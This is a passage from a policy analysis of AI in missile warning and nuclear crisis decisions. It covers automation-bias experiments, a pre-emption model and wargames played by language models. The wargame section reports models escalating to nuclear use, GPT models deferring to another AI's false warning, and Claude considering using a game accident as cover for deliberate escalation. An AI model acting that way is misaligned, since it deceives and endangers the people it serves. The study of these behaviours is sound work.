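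Only a veto before the first launch could have saved the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, because the missiles fired as soon as the launchers were ready. For flight 752 and the jets over the Red Sea, a veto might still have worked between the first missile and the second. A pause between shots, long enough for a cancellation to arrive, would help a crew that has just learned of its mistake, but it could get the crew killed if a real salvo is incoming.

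### The missing measurement

No public measurement exists of how long people take to override AI-enabled missile or border warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries use AI advice as limited. Their own experiment tested whether people changed an answer, not how long they would take to stop a response. The five minutes in the Truman strike group come from a single case in which AI was not a known factor.

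An exercise could measure how quickly a person can overrule a machine warning. Working crews would work full-length shifts at their normal consoles while testers fed them recorded sensor data. Most shifts would contain no attack, but a few would contain a real one and a few a false alarm, so that a crew could not succeed by cancelling everything. Testers would randomly assign crews to work with or without the AI, and under an approval or a veto design. In some runs, they would cut a radio link or feed in conflicting data from the second sensor.

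To measure how quickly a crew can overrule a warning, researchers would record when the alert appeared, when someone first voiced a doubt, when the crew asked for other evidence and received it, when the commander decided, and when confirmation came that the launcher had stopped. They should publish the slowest times as well as the average, count every crew that never cancelled as a failure instead of dropping it from the figures, and report how many real attacks the crews wrongly dismissed.

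The driving studies found that people take control faster once they have done it before, so only the first false alarm each crew faces would show how it performs without practice. The test would therefore need many crews. If 59 crews each faced one false alarm and all of them stopped the response in time, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of similar crews would do the same. A small country may not have 59 warning crews, and would have to combine results over several years of training or accept less certainty.

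## Do operators trust machine warnings too much or too little?

Experiments have found that people trust machine warnings both too much and too little, and that their earlier experience with a machine strongly affects which error they make. An officer who believes a false alarm will not try to overrule it, however much time remains, while one who has stopped believing the machine may quickly dismiss a warning of a real attack.

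### The flight-simulator studies

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

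The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of those six on average, while students who worked without it missed 3 per cent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65 per cent of them even though the gauges or the map showed they were wrong. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed them all.

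These students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Knowing that it made mistakes was therefore not enough to make them check it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over the job of watching made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. A buyer who looked only at that score would have chosen the aid without seeing what happened on the few occasions when it failed.

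Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message in a simulated flight, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a real fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using paper checklists.

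These experiments are more than 25 years old, and nobody's life depended on the outcome, so the percentages do not apply to a warning centre. The distinction between the two kinds of error has lasted.

### Why a reliable machine gets fewer checks

More accurate automation can make over-reliance worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort and, when the machine is reliable, nearly always confirms what it displayed. After several hundred confirmations, most people check less carefully and miss the rare error.

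This need not mean more accidents. Suppose a machine gives wrong advice ten times in 100 and its operator catches eight of the ten errors, so two get through. A better machine is wrong only once in 100, but its operator has come to trust it and catches only one error in five. On average, 0.8 errors per 100 then get through, less than half as many as before. But planners who assumed that the operator would still catch eight errors in ten would expect 0.2, and would underestimate the danger by a factor of four.

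That mistake is easy to make in early warning, where governments count on people as the final safeguard. A duty officer might see an AI make thousands of correct classifications before its first serious error, far more than any student sees in a laboratory.

### West Point cadets and civilians

The best evidence from a military setting comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify the plane.

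In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in an earlier survey.

They measured the two kinds of error using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against all three features.

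| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials, including the half or so in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The adjusted estimates use only the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, and account for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. Leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles both rates. The adjusted estimates are the better guide for a commander who wants to know how often a wrong label would sway an officer. They suggest about one time in 12 for cadets and between one in five and one in six for civilians.

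Kahn and colleagues count the trials in the third row as rejections of correct advice, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This is doubtful, because their analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which over five easier rounds each comes to about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. If the AI was right in about 258 of those, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. But they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of the supposed rejections the cadet probably already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. True aversion could therefore be much rarer than 45 per cent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate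 distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions under pressure may explain the difference, but they did not test this. More than half of the invited cadets did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

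Cadets may also respond differently from serving officers, especially tired ones at the end of a night shift. The cadets' only stake in the test was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the points in their course. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the experiment is weak evidence about trust in a machine that is nearly always right.

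The experiment did not test what people miss when a machine gives no alert, which is its largest gap for early warning. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not reproduce the error that students in Skitka's study made on 41 per cent of events that the machine did not flag. A warning crew would make the same error if it missed a real launch because the AI had classified the launch as sunlight.

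### Is a little knowledge of AI a dangerous thing?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. They scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

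The people most easily swayed were ordinary adults with scores near the average. If the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make complete novices more trusting before longer training makes them more careful.

Two things weaken that inference. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched, including switches to correct advice, which are not mistakes. When Kahn and colleagues later looked only at trials with wrong advice, AI background made no detectable difference.

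### Petrov's choice in the laboratory

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 satellite alarm to be false. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

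Some participants had no AI. The others also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written but presented as the output of a language model trained on military data. One group with AI got sensible assessments in all four practice crises, while the other got one that was wildly wrong. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of an attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

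Among participants whose AI had always been sensible, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail once. With 113 people in total, these percentages correspond to 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the whole effect comes from about eight extra launches.

Four good assessments were enough to produce that trust, and Tao notes that real officers might have years of good experience with a system. They might also be much more careful when a launch would kill people. Most participants reported no significant expertise, and all faced the same single test crisis. Tao had no group that received the same warning from a human analyst, so some participants may have deferred to any confident adviser, human or machine.

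The low launch rate after one failure suggests that seeing a system fail may reduce automation bias. But the fifth crisis contained only a false warning, so it is unknown whether the same participants would have believed a true one. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system more after seeing it fail. Practice with failures could therefore lead operators to dismiss true warnings instead of believing false ones.

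Tao also gave the crises to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the AI's warning. When the warning came from an AI that had always been sensible, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. A second AI that reads the first one's conclusion may therefore defer to it much as people do.

### Why false alarms make people ignore real ones

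Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or less carefully, after many false alarms. This tendency is partly learned. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. That may do little harm when nine alarms in ten are real, but if only one in 1,000 is real and people answer one in 1,000, they will almost certainly ignore the real one.

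Workload has the same effect even on operators who want to check every alarm. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a crew can do 48 in an eight-hour shift. If it receives 100 alarms, it must skip about half of them or spend less than five minutes on each.

The habit of dismissing alarms is also hard to break because dismissal is nearly always the right decision. An officer who dismisses a peacetime alarm will see nothing happen and feel vindicated. In a crisis, an alarm from the same detector is far more likely to be real, but the officer will react out of habit after months of harmless alerts.

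Alarm fatigue and automation bias both grow out of ordinary learning, and a single warning system can cause both. Its alarms are usually wrong, so the crew stops believing them. When it gives no alarm, it is almost always right because attacks are rare, so the crew stops looking for what it might have missed. In quiet times, both habits make a surprise attack harder to catch. During a crisis, when officers expect an attack, the greater danger of over-reliance is that they will accept a false alarm, because they have less reason to question one that fits their fears.

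An AI filter that removed most false alarms before anyone saw them would give crews time to examine the remaining warnings and more reason to take them seriously. But crews would also find it harder to doubt a false alarm that got through the filter.

### Unchecked answers from language models

Language models add a further problem, because they give reasons for their answers in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three main experiments in which people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot but weren't told that it gave right or wrong answers at random. In the first experiment they consulted it about half the time, and then adopted its answer in 93 per cent of cases when it was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgment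 with little scrutiny.

The 80 per cent overstates how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the obvious ones that many people would have given anyway, and those who consulted it may have been the least sure of themselves. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure. People solved 46 per cent of the puzzles without the chatbot, 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident with the chatbot (77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

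In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit did not reliably change how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers, but those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one than participants with more time. An officer in a hurry might likewise sense that a report is wrong without having time to work out what is happening.

Doctors showed a more mixed pattern in a test of AI that cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. After seeing the AI's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

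Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong one. They kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the readers who accepted the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 faced a similar difficulty, because the report looked like properly sourced intelligence.

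### Training and feedback

Teaching people about automation bias has helped in at least one experiment. In a second study, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of flight task, alone or in pairs. Those taught about the two typical errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did printing "Verify" next to each one. None of these measures reduced how many events students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

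Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. The second person was busy with arithmetic problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, and people often make less effort when they share a task. A warning centre with two officers at one screen should not assume that they provide two independent checks.

General training in AI does not guarantee that people will resist its bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

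The evidence for feedback is stronger. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants immediately whether each of their answers was right, and paid them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong chatbot answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and these participants still followed most of the wrong answers.

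Missile-warning crews could get similar feedback on the launches they track every day, because they can usually find out later what each one was. They cannot get it for real attacks, so exercises would have to supply both true and false warnings. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of its new language-model tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

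### What the display should show

Raw data let an officer check an AI, but people might not look at them. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid, and Tao's participants could read all 25 indicators. The crew of USS Vincennes had the airliner's true altitude and still reported that it was descending. Raw data probably help most when the display highlights conflicts, for example by flagging that the radar has found nothing where the satellite shows a missile.

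Explanations from the AI are a poor safeguard against over-trust. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews medical research, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

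Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's is a popular remedy, but it has not eliminated the problem. The cadets and Chanda's physicians all answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Those switches corrected 29 errors but overturned 38 correct judgments, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they overturned correct judgments, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

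None of these experiments included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they cannot show how much worse people would have done in that order. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. But in a command post, recording first judgments also lets a commander see when an officer's assessment changed only after the AI's alert and so does not independently confirm it.

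Describing a machine as reliable can influence trained people. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Civilians their age responded almost identically to all the advisers. Yet the 'well-tested' advisers in this experiment were wrong just as often as the others. Operators who take such labels seriously depend on whoever writes them to get them right. A badly calibrated confidence score could lead a conscientious officer to believe an alarm that is almost certainly false.

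## When does a faster warning make war more likely?

A government that believes an attack is coming can still wait. Whether it does depends largely on how much it expects to lose if the other side strikes first, and AI can change that expected loss as well as the warning.

An armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night would both prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether the same thing could happen to two governments that both want to avoid war, even if they are rational and understand their predicament. Each side's fear gives the other a further reason for fear, so a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect.

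### A model of pre-emption

Suppose a government thinks its neighbour may be about to attack, and can either strike first or wait. Striking first costs it *a*, whatever the neighbour had planned. Waiting costs it *b* if the attack comes and nothing if it does not. If *p* is the government's estimate of the chance of attack, waiting costs *p × b* on average, so striking first is cheaper when

*p > a ÷ b*

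If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, for example, the threshold is 0.6, and the government strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. AI that finds targets faster could lower *a*, because a first strike would destroy more of the missiles that the neighbour could fire back. If *a* falls to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3.

Now an alarm suggests that the neighbour is preparing to attack. The government had put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and the alarm is 20 times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack rise from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51 per cent. The government with faster targeting strikes and the one with slower targeting does not, although both have the same sensors and trust them equally. If their estimates are sound, almost half of such alarms are false.

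Faster warning can also reduce *b*. A government with several hours' notice can move its launchers out of their bases and its people into shelters, so the neighbour's first strike does less damage.

| Illustrative case | Cost of striking first (*a*) | Cost of letting the rival strike first (*b*) | Threshold | Response at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower targeting | 60 | 100 | 60% | Holds |
| Faster targeting | 30 | 100 | 30% | Strikes |
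| Slower targeting, early dispersal | 60 | 70 | 86% | Holds |
| Faster targeting, early dispersal | 30 | 70 | 43% | Strikes |
| Rival can retaliate whatever happens | 90 | 100 | 90% | Holds |

In this model, a government is more willing to wait when software gives it extra time for protection, and less willing when software gives it extra time for targeting. A government that buys both kinds may end up more ready to strike than before.

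Greater accuracy can also make war more likely. Suppose AI removes four-fifths of the false alarms, so that an alarm is 100 times more likely before an attack than in peace. An alarm now raises the estimated chance of an attack from 5 to 84 per cent. The government with the 60 per cent threshold would not have struck on a single alarm from the old system, but it strikes on one from the new system. It gets fewer false alarms, but each of them can now start a war. The government with the 30 per cent threshold was already striking on the old alarms, so the improvement prevents most of its mistaken wars.

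### When the rival is watching

Suppose the first government holds its fire but sends its launchers into the countryside as a precaution. Its rival also began by putting the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. If the rival thinks such movements are five times as likely before an attack as at other times, its estimate rises to about 21 per cent.

That is still below every threshold in the table, so the precaution alone does not start a war. But the rival would now strike on much weaker evidence. If a government with a 30 per cent threshold puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, it would strike only on evidence at least eight times as likely to appear before an attack as in peacetime. At 21 per cent, the evidence need only be 1.6 times as likely, and a garbled radio message might be enough.

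If the rival disperses its own launchers and the first government interprets this in the same way, the first government's estimate rises from 51 to 84 per cent. A government with slower targeting and dispersed launchers would strike at 86 per cent, so one more ambiguous signal could be enough to trigger a strike.

The jump to 84 per cent is a mistake, because a rival that has just watched its neighbour disperse launchers will probably do the same whether or not it means to attack. Its precautions therefore reveal little about its plans, and a government that remembers this should raise its estimate much less. It still can't ignore the precautions, because a frightened rival is closer to striking. To judge how far to discount them, each side has to know what the other has seen and when, which is harder if software on both sides is raising alerts within minutes.

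The model leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis. They can respond partially, by raising alert levels, sending up fighters or hitting a single radar post. They can also wait an hour for better evidence or telephone the other capital, which may change the estimate more than any sensor could. The model treats the fear of retaliation as a single average loss, although a leader may refuse any gamble that could lose a city. Diplomacy and fear usually make a first strike less likely than the thresholds suggest, while partial responses can calm a crisis or worsen it. The numbers can therefore help show whether a change in technology makes war more or less likely, but they can't be used to predict a war.

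### Why AI need not destabilise

The argument that faster warning need not make war more likely depends on nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. If the rival has enough of them, a government that strikes first ends up almost as badly off as one that lets the rival strike first, because retaliation follows either way. Faster targeting therefore makes little difference to *a*. A government whose own forces are secure also has no need to hurry, since it can wait to find out whether an attack is real and still retaliate.

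Deterrence depends on how many of a state's weapons would survive a first strike, not how many it owns. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that this can reverse the usual argument for smaller arsenals. If a first strike destroys 80 per cent of a state's missiles, 20 survive from an arsenal of 100, but only five from an arsenal of 25. A treaty that cut both sides from 100 to 25 could therefore make a first strike more tempting.

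Better warning also makes surprise attacks harder. An attacker cannot count on destroying much if it expects the other side to notice its preparations and disperse its forces. When a good detector raises no alarm, an attack is less likely. If the detector catches 80 per cent of planned attacks and sounds in 4 per cent of peaceful periods, the absence of an alarm lowers an estimated 5 per cent chance of attack to about 1 per cent.

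*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that militaries and leaders have reason to be slow to hand nuclear decisions to software they cannot fully test, because militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. The article argues that the danger is greatest where governments doubt that their forces would survive. It suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than countries with more secure arsenals. It also warns against trusting AI too little, because officers who ignore a good system lose extra time they might have used to expose a false warning.

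### Why it might

That argument fails if AI makes the surviving weapons easier to find. Drones could watch the roads that missile trucks use, and software could combine the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines as they pass.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that this would probably not be enough for a disarming strike. The attacker would have to track all the trucks at once, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have little power and cannot easily send messages. Even if an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. With 100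 launchers, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

A government that fears the other side can see its launchers has a reason to use them early, even if the other side has lost track of half of them. An attacker that trusts a faulty tracking system too much could underestimate the retaliation a first strike would bring.

The importance of a rival's software is also hard to judge from outside. Satellite images can show how many launchers a rival has, but not how its warning system weighs evidence or what it recommends, and an overnight update could change both without any visible sign. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), James Johnson argued in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) that opaque machine reasoning and shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends. In the model, a government that cannot estimate its rival's threshold may assume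 it is low, which gives the government a reason to lower its own.

Having less time to respond also tempts governments to decide in advance. A government that expects to lose its leaders or its communications in the first minutes can adopt launch on warning, as the Pentagon says China is moving towards doing, or it can authorise others to launch. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

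### Perimeter and delegated launch authority

The best-known example of delegation is Perimeter, a Soviet system built during the Cold War. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In the most common version, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack, notify the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order to launch. The American system automated only the sending of launch orders, and a person had to activate it first.

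Perimeter, which did not use machine learning, could have made Soviet leaders more patient. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. An attacker would also see less to gain from killing them, but only if it knew about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

A system that treats silence from headquarters as a possible sign of attack creates a new kind of false alarm. The silence could mean that a strike has destroyed headquarters, but it could also result from a power failure or a cyberattack. If that coincided with a sensor error, the two faults together would look like the attack the system was built to detect. Giving more people the authority to launch adds to the risk. If 50 commanders could each launch, and each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so by mistake during a crisis, the chance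 of at least one mistaken launch would be about 5 per cent.

AI could make delegation more attractive by appearing to reduce errors. It might also make threats more believable. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats may have gained credibility because they left less room for human control. A government could therefore want automation because it limits human control, even though this also makes it harder to stop a response to a false alarm.

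### Language models in wargames

No war has tested these arguments, so researchers have turned to simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

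Those models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now outdated, and the results depended on the set-up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They ran each version only ten times. The score also did not measure whether a nation had protected its interests, so a nation that surrendered everything could have received a low score.

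In Payne's 2026 simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and a random "accident" built into the game raised that choice to the top of the scale.

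These accidents are the closest thing in the design to a false alarm. Once a side had reached the nuclear rungs, each of its actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being more extreme than intended, and only that side knew it was an accident. Players could have explained the accident in a public statement, but in several games Claude instead considered using its own accident as cover for a deliberate escalation.

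Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. *The Prompt War* (2025) similarly argues that escalation patterns in long games between AI players are too complex to isolate simple causes. It proposes giving the AI many versions of one short text that differ only in a few key details.

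The rules and instructions also favoured escalation. The more forceful side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, which may help explain why no player chose any of the eight available concessions. According to the prompt for the "First Strike" scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. That amounts to setting *a* far below *b* and *p* close to one, so the model of pre-emption favours a strike. Claude nevertheless began one such game by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it doubted the intelligence.

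A much larger test had very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each question stood alone and offered a fixed list of options. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

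Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, which is half of what Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the way each side's moves provoked the other. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation.

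The models' choices in the benchmark also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that these differences may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The language a model reasons in may also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models faced one nuclear decision in an imaginary conflict, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

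### Human players, and humans with an AI adviser

None of those studies had human participants. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) ran the same game with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed some of the militia.

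For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, though with only 48 human teams the researchers could have missed moderate differences. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Making the simulated players "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath" had no significant effect. Their discussions were also implausibly harmonious, whereas in a real cabinet someone who disagrees sometimes stops a bad decision.

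The human teams' behaviour is more useful for judging warning systems. These experts' choices changed with whether China seemed to want escalation, but not detectably with how accurate the AI weapon was said to be or how well its crew had trained.

How a language model acts when it plays a leader in a simulation is weak evidence of how a real leader would act after consulting one. In the simulation, the model has to choose an action and often has a game to win. When a model advises a leader, its answer passes through people who may reject it, ask for alternatives or never read it. Those people also fear for their families and answer to voters, generals or a party. The outcome therefore depends on how far people follow the AI as well as on the AI's own tendencies.

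Evidence on that second part is thin and mixed. In the experiment that Tao summarised, a false AI warning made people much more willing to launch if the AI had always been sensible before. By contrast, in a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 people, neither a chatbot nor a human adviser changed how participants split possible lottery winnings between themselves and a charity. People may hold firmer views on their own money than on an unfamiliar military crisis, so that result is weak evidence of how a president would respond to a warning.

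An AI adviser can also give different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to the same model five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions. On 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked once would get a single answer with a fluent rationale, and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

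## How does AI change warning on the Korean Peninsula?

The centre of Seoul lies 40 to 50 kilometres from North Korea, and about half of South Korea's 51 million people live in or around the capital. The two Koreas stopped fighting in 1953 under an armistice and never signed a peace treaty. The Military Demarcation Line between them is about 248 kilometres long, with a demilitarised zone (DMZ) extending roughly two kilometres on each side.

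At these distances a weapon arrives within minutes. A projectile that takes the lowest-energy path over a distance of *R* metres stays in the air for about

*flight time in seconds = √(2R ÷ 9.8)*

| Launched from | Distance to Seoul | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery behind the front line | 50 km | 1 min 40 s |
| Missile launcher near the front | 100 km | 2 min 20 s |
| Pyongyang area | 195 km | 3 min 20 s |
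| Sohae launch site, in the north-west | 300 km | 4 min 10 s |

The formula leaves out air resistance and the time the engine burns, so many real flights last longer, though a missile on a flatter, faster path can arrive sooner. In January 2022 Yoon Suk-yeol, then a presidential candidate, said a missile flying above Mach 5 could reach the capital region in under a minute. At Mach 5 a missile covers about 100 kilometres in a minute, so his claim is true only for launches fairly close to the border.

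None of these flights leaves time for a considered decision. In the earlier worked example, the steps other than deciding took 320 seconds even with AI, while a missile from Pyongyang would land after about 200 seconds. Warning of a missile in flight can still set off sirens and guide interceptors, which crews fire under existing orders. AI could help with both. But a government that wants to choose its response before the first missile lands has to base that choice on signs of launch preparations.

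### Who decides

South Korea's president commands its armed forces. In peacetime the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directs the troops, and since October 2024 a Strategic Command has controlled the missiles meant to strike the North. In wartime most South Korean forces come under Combined Forces Command. An American general leads this command, which answers to both countries' presidents. The same general, currently Xavier Brunson, heads US Forces Korea and the UN Command, which supervises the armistice and controls access to the southern half of the DMZ.

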